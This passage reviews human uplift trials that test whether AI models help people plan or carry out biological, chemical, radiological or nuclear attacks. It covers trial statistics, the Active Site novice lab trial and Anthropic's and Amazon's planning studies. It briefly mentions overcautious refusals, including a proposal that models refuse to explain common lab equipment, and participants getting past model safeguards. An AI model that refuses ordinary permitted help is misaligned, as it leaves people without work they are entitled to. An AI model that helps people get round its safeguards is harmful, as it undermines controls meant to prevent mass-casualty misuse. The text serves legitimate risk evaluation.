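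**Untrained users.** A model can't help people who don't know how to use it. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might do well after six months of learning. All participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, which might have helped them troubleshoot. Participants who used the AI more did no better at growing cells, which may mean that more practice wouldn't have helped, or that people used the AI more when they were struggling.

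A trial can miss a real effect because it is too short. Someone who would have succeeded in the twelfth week counts as a failure in an eight-week trial. METR also notes that outsiders may spend months building tools that make a model more useful. A trial measures what people can do with the model now, but a release decision also depends on what they will be able to do after a few years of practice, especially if anyone can download the model. Longer trials capture more of this later progress, but they also leave more time for other problems to arise.

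**AI in the control group.** Control participants can open a chatbot at home, whereas those in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. Suppose AI doubles success from 20% to 40%, and one control participant in five secretly uses it with the full benefit. The control group's success rate then rises to 24%, and the power of the 75-person example falls from 85% to about 68%. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

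Practitioners suggest locking down laptops, scheduling the two groups separately, and letting participants admit to cheating without penalty at the end of the trial. Bonuses for success make participants more like determined attackers, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

A model's refusals can hide its ability in an uplift trial, as they can in proxy tests, and the trial then partly measures how well participants get around the safeguards. But retraining the model not to refuse can sometimes make it perform worse, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

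A company can update a model without telling the researchers who are studying it. Paskov and colleagues regard this as the one problem with no real precedent in other fields. One interviewee noticed while planning a cybersecurity study that a model had started refusing far more often, even though its name hadn't changed.

In the laboratory trial, the AI group received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the group got each model at the same time, so the comparison with the control group was still fair. But the result reflects a changing set of models, and participants had little time with the newest ones. Practitioners want developers to keep a fixed version available throughout a study.

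### Whom to recruit

Experimenters cannot recruit real attackers, so they use stand-ins, often students, whose motives are different. But they can choose participants whose skill matches the threat model. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum skill level for each field. In biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject.

People disagree about whether uplift trials should study novices. The argument for novices is that they vastly outnumber trained biologists, so if the wish to cause mass harm is about equally rare in both groups, most people who have it will know little biology.

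A trial might recruit skilled people because a model probably helps them sooner than it helps novices. They know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, whereas Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to do either. A developer that waits for uplift among novices could therefore notice the danger late. Members with graduate degrees led Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme, which is also some reason to worry about trained people.

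The number of novices affects how much harm to expect once novices can succeed. But people with partial training are better participants for a trial meant to give early warning, particularly if SecureBio is right that they will cause harm first.

Trials with skilled people are harder to run. A recent PhD and a professor with twenty years in virology are both experts, but in a small trial, differences that large can hide the effect of AI. One solution is to compare each person with themselves by having everyone do one task with AI and a similar task without it, with half of the participants starting with AI. This requires two equally difficult tasks, and what people learn from the first may help them with the second.

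METR adds that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Research that could help an attacker also needs closer oversight. METR wants pilot studies to begin now so that the methods are ready when developers need them.

### Trials that describe instead of test

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject the idea that uplift studies should test a hypothesis. In their pilot study, ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still give the AI group a lead at least that large about one time in four.

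They argue that people vary too much, and that success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They say researchers should instead record in detail what people do, where they get stuck and what mistakes they make. While preparing the study, for example, the team found that a voice and video version of ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. This led the team to suggest a possible safeguard: models could refuse to give instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

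Detailed observation is worth having, and the 33 guidelines also include collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, but it cannot replace an estimate of the effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that nobody currently needs a single go or no-go answer from these studies. But a developer with a capability threshold has to decide which side of it a model is on, and a detailed description of ten people can't show that uplift is below a given margin.

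Their advice on sample size is also loose. They suggest putting at least 100 people in the AI group if a dedicated attacker would have only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, so that the study can catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up is different from the chance of succeeding. And if 1% of people succeed, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no successes.

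### What a trial costs

Cost is a weaker objection to human trials than it seems, since the laboratory trial cost less than LAB-Bench. The trial cost about $12,000 per participant, but METR's Luca Righetti, who helped run it, notes that most of the costs were fixed and that adding another model for existing participants is straightforward.

A set of questions is cheaper to reuse, but it can rule out a danger only until models outperform the experts. Righetti notes that this has often taken only months. Developers then have to pay for a new set.

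Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can manage operations, is a bigger obstacle than money. A larger trial would make that shortage worse. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% with 85% power would take about 800 people, more than five times as many as the laboratory trial had, and each would need bench space, materials and supervision for weeks.

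## Biology in the laboratory: high test scores and a trial without a clear effect

The trial with 153 novices is the largest test so far of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund it. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

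### What the novices had to do

The threat model is a person with almost no laboratory experience who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence and has nobody to ask for help. Participants used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks. Three formed the core series: keeping human cells alive and multiplying, joining pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids, and using cells to produce a virus that cannot replicate on its own. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

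About four in five participants were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, a third from other technical subjects, and the rest from the humanities and other fields. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers.

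After the laboratory work ended, the team cut the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received only small amounts of DNA. The grading was blind, and the team made the change before finding out who had used AI, so that knowledge could not have biased the result.

Participants had an easier job than a real attacker in some ways. The team supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Passing all three core tasks would therefore not have shown that someone could build a dangerous virus alone.

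### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This difference is no reason to think that AI made people perform worse, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

The table compares the success rates with those that Hong and colleagues assumed when they decided how many people to recruit.

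| | Without AI, assumed | Without AI, actual | With AI, assumed | With AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The assumptions were close for growing cells without AI but far too high for the other two tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, but it gave no advantage there. The AI group did slightly better on the warm-up (82% against 78%) and on measuring RNA (10% against 7%).

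AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who stayed for nearly the whole study, the difference was 17 points and statistically significant (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

Hong and colleagues conclude that AI improved performance on this task. They may be right, but the evidence is fairly weak. They tested four tasks separately without lowering the P value threshold for significance, which a common correction would set at about 0.0125. The significant result also excludes people who attended less, which partly undoes the random assignment.

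People with AI also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into steps and tracked 22 of them. On 21, a larger share of the AI group completed the step than of the group without AI. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17.) The exception was the last step of assembling DNA. These 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. When Hong and colleagues analysed each task's steps together, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task.

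### Two intervals with the same upper end

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combines evidence from all five tasks and accounts for differences in skill between participants. They decided to do this after seeing the results.

| What the risk ratio measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core sequence, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
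| Completing the core sequence, from the statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Completing one "typical" task of this kind, from the statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Two of the intervals happen to end at 2.62. The first is a confidence interval for the whole core sequence, based on nine successes. The last is a credible interval for a single task, so the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside it if the model's assumptions are right. When Hong and colleagues write that the trial excludes effects above 2.6, they mean the effect on a single task.

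That limit doesn't apply to a whole project, because gains on separate tasks can multiply. If AI raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.42 on each of three unrelated tasks, it would raise the chance of completing all three by a factor of about 2.9. The model's estimate for the core sequence is much lower, partly because AI gave no advantage in assembling DNA.

All three intervals exclude a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of the smallest effect of concern, but none excludes a doubling. The trial could therefore somewhat reassure a developer that would strengthen its safeguards only after a fivefold increase, but not one that would do so after a doubling.

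The trial looks more conclusive in percentage points than as a ratio. A standard calculation from the raw counts gives a 95% interval from about 10 points in the control group's favour to about 7 points in the AI group's favour. This excludes the 21.6-point gain that the designers had assumed. Expressed as a ratio, however, that gain is a factor of about 2.1, which the trial does not exclude. The data therefore rule out a large rise in the share of novices who succeed, but still allow that share to double from a very low level.

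### Fewer successes than anyone expected

At the success rates the designers assumed, 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. But the tasks were much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot sessions had suggested. Given the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%).

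Outside forecasters had also been too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before the results were known, the median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence.

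Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Their median forecasts were that 30% of beginners would succeed with only the internet and 40% with AI access, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the differences between them may be partly chance.

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

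They regarded the trial as relevant, but not as a direct measure of the danger. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold difference, their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. They did not expect such a large effect soon, and predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

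METR thinks the trial was also useful because it measured how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial finds that AI adds 15 percentage points, people will have a measured baseline to compare it with.

### Why the models did not help more

The models scored high on written virology questions, but novices with access to them did not finish more work. The three main explanations are that the novices lacked hands-on skill, that they did not know how to use the models, and that the models gave them bad advice.

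Hands-on skill clearly matters. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory techniques better by watching than by reading. But 55% of the control group managed to grow cells on their own, even though this requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Far more people failed at assembling DNA, which involves a good deal of planning at a computer.

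The evidence about poor prompting is mixed. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models at all. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, and Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that previous experience with AI made a difference. But Zhang found that on computer-based problems, models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so novices leave some of a model's ability unused.

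The way evaluators write test questions may also hide this problem. Experts wrote the virology questions, so each one already includes the details that matter, in the right technical terms. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know to mention those details.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay about the trial, suggests that better training would help. Participants learned about prompting in general, but the essay argues that they needed to see specific uses, such as sending a model a photograph of an unfamiliar machine and asking what it does. It also points out that a real attacker could ask for help on forums or email a professor under a pretext, which neither group in the trial could do. It proposes letting both groups do so in future trials, so that AI would still be the only difference between them.

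The explanation with the most direct evidence is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but both groups asked for the right materials about equally often. Confidence in AI fell between the second and eighth weeks among people who had it, while people in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

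### Which materials participants used

To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. This takes no hands-on skill, so a good model should be able to help. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, checked whether the models helped.

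In the original data, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them appeared to have asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 produced the correct DNA. The other 44 failed despite apparently having the right materials, which suggests that their main problem was carrying out the lab work.

Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, so Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

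| AI group, DNA assembly task | People |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the right materials, as first recorded | 56 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Used the right pieces and a suitable method | 29 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 |

So only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The success rate among the original 56 would have been 21%.

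The 41% is an upper estimate of how often novices can do the bench work once they have a workable plan. It excludes the 31 people who used the wrong pieces or method, some of whom would probably have failed even with the right ones. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful or able in general. If none of the 31 could have done the bench work, the rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%.

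We can use the same figures to estimate roughly how much people could have gained from better advice. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and then done as well as the 29, about 25 would have produced the correct DNA. That is 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. This would be a substantial gain, but it is a best case, and about two-thirds of the AI group would still have failed.

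Rodriguez and colleagues read the conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, though participants may also have made some wrong choices by ignoring good advice. They also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes and handled badly written prompts much better. This last finding connects two of the explanations, because a novice's poor question made a mid-2025 model more likely to give bad advice.

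Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. Their evidence fits the ABC-Bench results, in which 2026 models designed DNA better than most of the biologists tested. But checking a model's advice is a proxy test, even when the questions come from a real trial. The new models would have removed one obstacle for many participants, but only another trial can show how many of them would then have finished.

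### The dispute over tacit knowledge

If novices fail mainly because they lack practice, better advice from AI will not make them much more dangerous. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. They see a wide gap between using AI to describe a biological threat and carrying out the work, but they think AI might narrow it by passing on some of the skills that people usually take years to acquire.

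Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience gives much less protection than people assume. Like several members of the reanalysis team, they work at SecureBio. They object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common faults takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented fault takes years.

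They believe that only the hardest skills are a serious barrier, and that the simplest route to causing harm does not require them. As evidence that basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. They add that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

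The trial supports Jia and colleagues on growing cells, which more than half of the control group learned within eight weeks without a teacher. It supports them less on the whole sequence, which only about 6% of all participants completed. University students and competition teams usually have teachers and colleagues, whereas the trial's participants worked without human guidance. They also had only 156 hours in the laboratory, and a determined attacker could spend much longer.

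Both sides agree that expert judgement is hard to acquire. They disagree mainly about whether an attacker needs it, and a trial with a harmless virus can't settle that. Jia and colleagues' case depends heavily on their claim about the simplest route, and that claim is hard to test safely or discuss in detail.

How much AI can help depends on which kind of skill is missing. A chatbot can't practise for someone, but it can tell them which materials to choose or what probably went wrong. The reanalysis suggests that participants lacked both kinds of skill in the DNA task. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 lacked a workable plan, which a better model could have given them. Another 17 had a workable plan but still failed because of mistakes at the bench, too little time or problems that nobody identified.

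### Other laboratory studies

Before the large trial, the main published comparison was the ten-person Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues. The AI group, which used OpenAI's o1, did better on the first attempt, and the difference appeared on the second of three days. Nearly everyone passed the first day, but three of the five people in the AI group passed the second, compared with only one of the four remaining in the control group.

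After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The control group's total is unclear, because the paper reports one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, but a total of three.

Experts also stepped in when participants in either group got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike. The pilot's results are consistent with either a large effect or no effect. Some participants complained that o1's answers were so long that sorting through them took time away from the experiment, which shows that AI can also slow people down.

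The UK's AI Security Institute has reported more striking results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, it found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

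These results do not contradict the Active Site trial. The fivefold figure is for writing a plan, while many of the trial's participants failed when trying to carry one out. The finding that novices *can* succeed with AI also doesn't show how many would have succeeded without it. In the trial's control group, five people completed the core sequence with only the internet. Hong and colleagues place the institute's laboratory work among earlier studies that were very small, short or both.

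Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with trained biologists, although they may be the first people whom AI helps to do something dangerous. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, which had a different purpose. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method of joining DNA, and laboratory tests showed a 79-fold improvement. This suggests that a model can contribute a lot when the bench work is competent, but the study did not compare scientists with and without AI.

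Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a Google, Google DeepMind and MIT report on everyday research, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the novice trial with models from 2026. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study and could extend the method to more skilled participants, such as PhD students.

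## Biology on paper and on the computer: trials that did find an effect

Experimenters can run an uplift trial without a laboratory by asking people with and without AI to answer questions, complete a computer task or write a plan, and then marking the results. Such a trial has real users and a control group, which a proxy test lacks. It is shorter than a laboratory trial, taking hours or days, and stops before any physical work. Anthropic runs these trials because a quiz can't show whether a model's knowledge is useful to someone doing a task. Most such trials from 2025 and 2026 found at least some benefit from AI.

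### Novices and eight sets of problems

The broadest of these trials comes from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Zhang reports that 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. When they had AI, they could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4. Novices in the laboratory trial had roughly the same models.

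Ten of the 57 people, mostly with backgrounds such as film, English or psychology, answered all the questions in six of the eight sets over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each of them typically did one long coding task, and the team chose at random whether they had AI. The results on six sets therefore come from only ten people, though each person's work with AI could be compared with their own work without it.

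People did better with AI on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. On a similar test about handling human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it. The largest gain came on the DNA design task from ABC-Bench, where the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78 out of 1.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, including both of the tests above. But the experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The experts might have done better with equal time.

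AI made no difference on the task of designing DNA orders that get past safety screening, because neither group scored any points. That result is probably out of date, since the best model from 2026 scored 0.78 on the same kind of task without human help.

### What "4.16 times" means

The study's main finding is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The ratio of those two accuracies is about 3.4, which doesn't match the reported 4.16.

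The 4.16 figure does fit accuracies of 5% and 17% as an odds ratio, which is how the paper labels the confidence interval. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 5 to 95, or 0.053. At 17%, they are 17 to 83, or 0.205. The ratio of the two is 3.9. Rounding explains the gap between 3.9 and 4.16, since an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy from exactly 5% to 18%.

So people were about three and a half times as accurate with AI, which is still a large gain. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so someone who starts at 5% accuracy would end up between 12% and 27%.

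The difference between an odds ratio and a ratio of accuracies matters more on easier tasks. If people already got half the answers right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise their accuracy to 81%, which is 1.6 times as high. Misreading the odds ratio as "four times as accurate" would give an accuracy of 200%, which is impossible.

Even with AI, people got about five answers in six wrong, partly because three of the eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, gave no credit for partly correct answers. They also had trouble telling which answers were right. With AI, they scored only about 45% on average when they reported being 100% confident.

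### When the model does better alone

Zhang also compared the novices with models that answered the questions by themselves.

| | Novices with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

Novices would have roughly doubled their score on the molecular biology questions by copying the model's answers. Many tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. A novice often doesn't know enough to pick the right answer from several plausible ones. In this study, people who deferred more to the models did better.

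A more experienced user would therefore probably get more uplift than was measured. This applies mainly to tasks where the answer is the finished product, which it isn't in laboratory work.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, is the main exception. Novices with AI beat even the best model on it, and the team suggests that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems, but the evidence for this is thin. The study used 18 of the exam's questions, and the novices' score of 27.8% is equivalent to five right answers. With one fewer, they would have been about level with the best model. Some participants also found exam questions posted in full online, so the team stopped collecting data on the exam early.

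### The task where AI did not help

The eighth set was a long virology task in six parts. People scored lower with AI (53.4%) than without it (58.2%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 15 people attempted the task, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Zhang's explanation is that the team gave every participant the published paper describing the central method. Participants then had to understand the right source rather than find it, which left AI with less to contribute. The control group scored far higher here than on the virology and pathogen questions, which fits this explanation.

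The task had two other flaws. The participants' instructions left out a section worth three of the last part's ten marks, so the team marked that part out of seven. Two of the four models that attempted the task alone refused most or all of it, and the team scored each refusal as zero. These flaws make it hard to compare people with models, but they don't explain why AI didn't help, because both groups of people had the same instructions.

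Giving out the paper was reasonable if the people in the threat model would find it anyway. In that case, a control group that has the paper is the fairer comparison, because AI's advantage in searching would save these people time without changing what they could do. Otherwise, the task leaves out one of the main ways AI could help them.

### The first planning trials

In a planning trial, participants write out how they would carry out an attack or make a dangerous agent, and experts grade the plan. The early trials found little or no uplift. Gupta and colleagues summarise a 2024 RAND study in which 15 teams had either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64).

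OpenAI's 2024 trial was larger, with 50 experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and some also had GPT-4. The trial found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes. Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts that year and also found no significant uplift.

We can't learn much about current models from these trials. They also had little statistical power, especially RAND's, which had only 15 teams and could have detected only a very large effect.

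Few developers continued with such trials. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies. One part of that comparison, *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), credits only Anthropic with a trial. It evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 trial, perhaps because that trial tested an older model.

### Anthropic's trials since 2025

Anthropic has published a series of planning trials in its models' system cards. In each trial, some participants used a version of Claude without the usual safeguards.

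| Model | Participants and task | With AI / without | Result | Level set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Contractors, plan to acquire a biological weapon | 8–10 per group | 2.53 times the control score | Up to 2.8 times acceptable, 5 times a significant added risk |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | PhD-level experts, protocol for making a virus | 10 / 11 | 1.97 times, 5.8 critical failures | Over 2 times, or under 4.5 failures |
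| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Same task | 10 / 6 | 6.6 critical failures | Under 1.8 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Molecular biology PhDs, new biological workflows | 20 in total | About 2 times | Significant difference and some full successes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | PhD-level biologists, virus protocol | 12 / 6 | 4.3 critical failures | Under 1.8 failures |
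| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | PhD chemists, new chemical agent | 7 / 3 | Uplift, no figure given | None given |

For the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group using Opus 4 averaged 63%. A third group, using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 42%, or 1.70 times the control score.

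The result for Opus 4 was below the 2.8 level, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. That caution was justified, because each average has a margin of about 13 points, which the card doesn't define. Even if the margin is the spread between individual participants, which gives the narrowest interval, the uplift could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.6 times.

The trial also could not have reached Anthropic's upper level, which was five times the control score. The control group scored 25%, so even a group with perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. The alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two scores, which could be at most 0.75. The trial could therefore have reassured Anthropic but not confirmed the danger by Anthropic's own standard.

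By the time of Opus 4.5, the question had changed from whether AI helps people with basic training to whether it helps experts with highly specialised work. Anthropic asked PhD-level participants to write a step-by-step protocol for making a difficult virus. Graders checked 18 points in each protocol for critical failures, errors that would each ruin the procedure.

The uplift of 1.97 fell just short of the preset level of 2, but with about ten people per group, that difference is too small to be meaningful. Time limits also affected the scores. The Opus 4.5 trial lasted four days and an earlier one with Opus 4 lasted two, and the published ratios imply that the control group's average rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. If Anthropic had compared the Opus 4.5 group with the earlier control group, the uplift would have looked like 2.4.

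Three months later, Anthropic tightened its standard for a notable signal from an average below 4.5 critical failures to one below 1.8. The company said it had consulted experts and that the new threshold better reflected the obstacles people meet when they carry out a protocol physically. With Opus 4.6, the average was 6.6, which met neither threshold. Opus 4.6 also did worse than the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that results from such small groups vary considerably by chance.

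Anthropic reports that people using the next model, Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the old standard but was far from meeting the new one.

The stricter level is defensible because a protocol with even one critical failure doesn't work. If each of the 18 points failed independently and at the same rate, an average of 4.5 failures would leave about 0.6% of protocols with none, while an average of 1.8 would leave about 15%. Failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so the share with none could be higher at either average. For a catastrophic harm, the best protocol may matter more than the average one. The best protocol with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best with Opus 4.6.

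Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols without a human participant, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists therefore added little on average, even though they had PhDs.

The other trials with experts found that AI helped participants but did not lead to a convincing plan. In the trial of new biological workflows, people with AI scored about twice as high as the control group, but experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

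To test Mythos 5, Anthropic had five teams plan a biological catastrophe, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced AI user. Every plan had critical gaps. The card mentions no control group, so the exercise shows how good the plans were but not how much AI improved them.

The strongest sign of expert-level help came from a harmless task. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an AI expert, used Mythos 5 to design protection for a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could make up for missing specialist knowledge. That may be right, but general biologists would take the top two places by chance one time in five even if all six teams were equally good.

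### Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon

Gupta and colleagues' study for Amazon is much larger than any of Anthropic's trials. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, with 120 to 139 participants in each. Most participants played a lone attacker with $7,500, while those in the nuclear scenario planned how to obtain and smuggle material with a budget of $75,000. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

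The main criterion, for material uplift, was a significant gain of at least 10% of the scoring scale both in creating a plan and in revising one. Gupta and colleagues also set several secondary criteria in advance, including that experts rate the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 10% of plans and that the estimated chance of success reach a level based on past plots.

| | Material uplift | Plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Level from past plots |
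|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The first two columns conflict in the same way as a high test score and no clear uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans, yet the model did not improve chemical plans enough to count as material uplift. Good advice adds little if people can find equally good advice online, or if they don't manage to use it.

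The last column makes the radiological result look more distinctive than it is. In a database of past plots, 214 of 387 chemical plots led to the use of an agent, compared with 3 of 42 radiological ones. A radiological plan therefore needed only a 7% chance of delivery to cause concern, and the plans in all four fields reached that level. These estimates describe plans that people wrote or revised with the model and don't subtract what people managed without it, so they don't measure uplift.

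The model's effect depended on whether people were creating a plan or revising one. In the radiological scenario, technical experts put the average chance of delivery at 28% for plans that people created with the model and 17% for plans that people had written without it and then revised with it. In the chemical scenario, the model helped people improve the practical side of an existing plan, such as avoiding the police, but not the science. In at least one field, creating and revising gave significant results in opposite directions, so measuring only one could have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

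The split also raises doubt about the radiological finding. Gupta and colleagues list it as material uplift, but they describe a significant gain in creating plans, and their own rule also requires a similar gain in revising them. It is safer to treat the finding as a strong warning about creating radiological plans, which is roughly how Amazon used it when it added safeguards and tested again.

### How a grade can overstate practical success

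Nobody carries out the plans in these trials, so a grade is an expert's guess about what would happen, and those guesses vary widely. For the same plans in Amazon's biological scenario, specialists in terrorism and policing put the average chance of mass casualties at about 20%, while technical specialists put it at 2.6%, the figure Amazon used.

Grading a plan step by step can also make it look better than it is. Amazon told graders to judge each step as if all the earlier ones had worked. This makes scores easier to compare across steps, but a plan with good marks at every step can still be unlikely to work as a whole. Amazon asked for separate estimates for the whole plan, which avoids the problem if experts can make such estimates well.

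Graders may also reward detail that would not help anyone do the work. Zhang found that people with AI wrote longer answers, with more step-by-step lists. In Anthropic's tests of the models alone, Mythos 5 scored lower than an earlier model on one long virology task, partly because its shorter answers skipped small steps that earned marks. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5 was less capable. If so, adding detail can probably raise a score even when ability has not improved.

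Someone with a perfect protocol still has to do the physical work. Anthropic makes this point about its own virus task, which it says is difficult even for experts. The novice trials suggest that the gap between work on a computer and work in a laboratory can be large. With models from mid-2025, novices with AI were far better than those without it at designing DNA on a computer, but no better at assembling it in a laboratory.

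### How a grade can understate it

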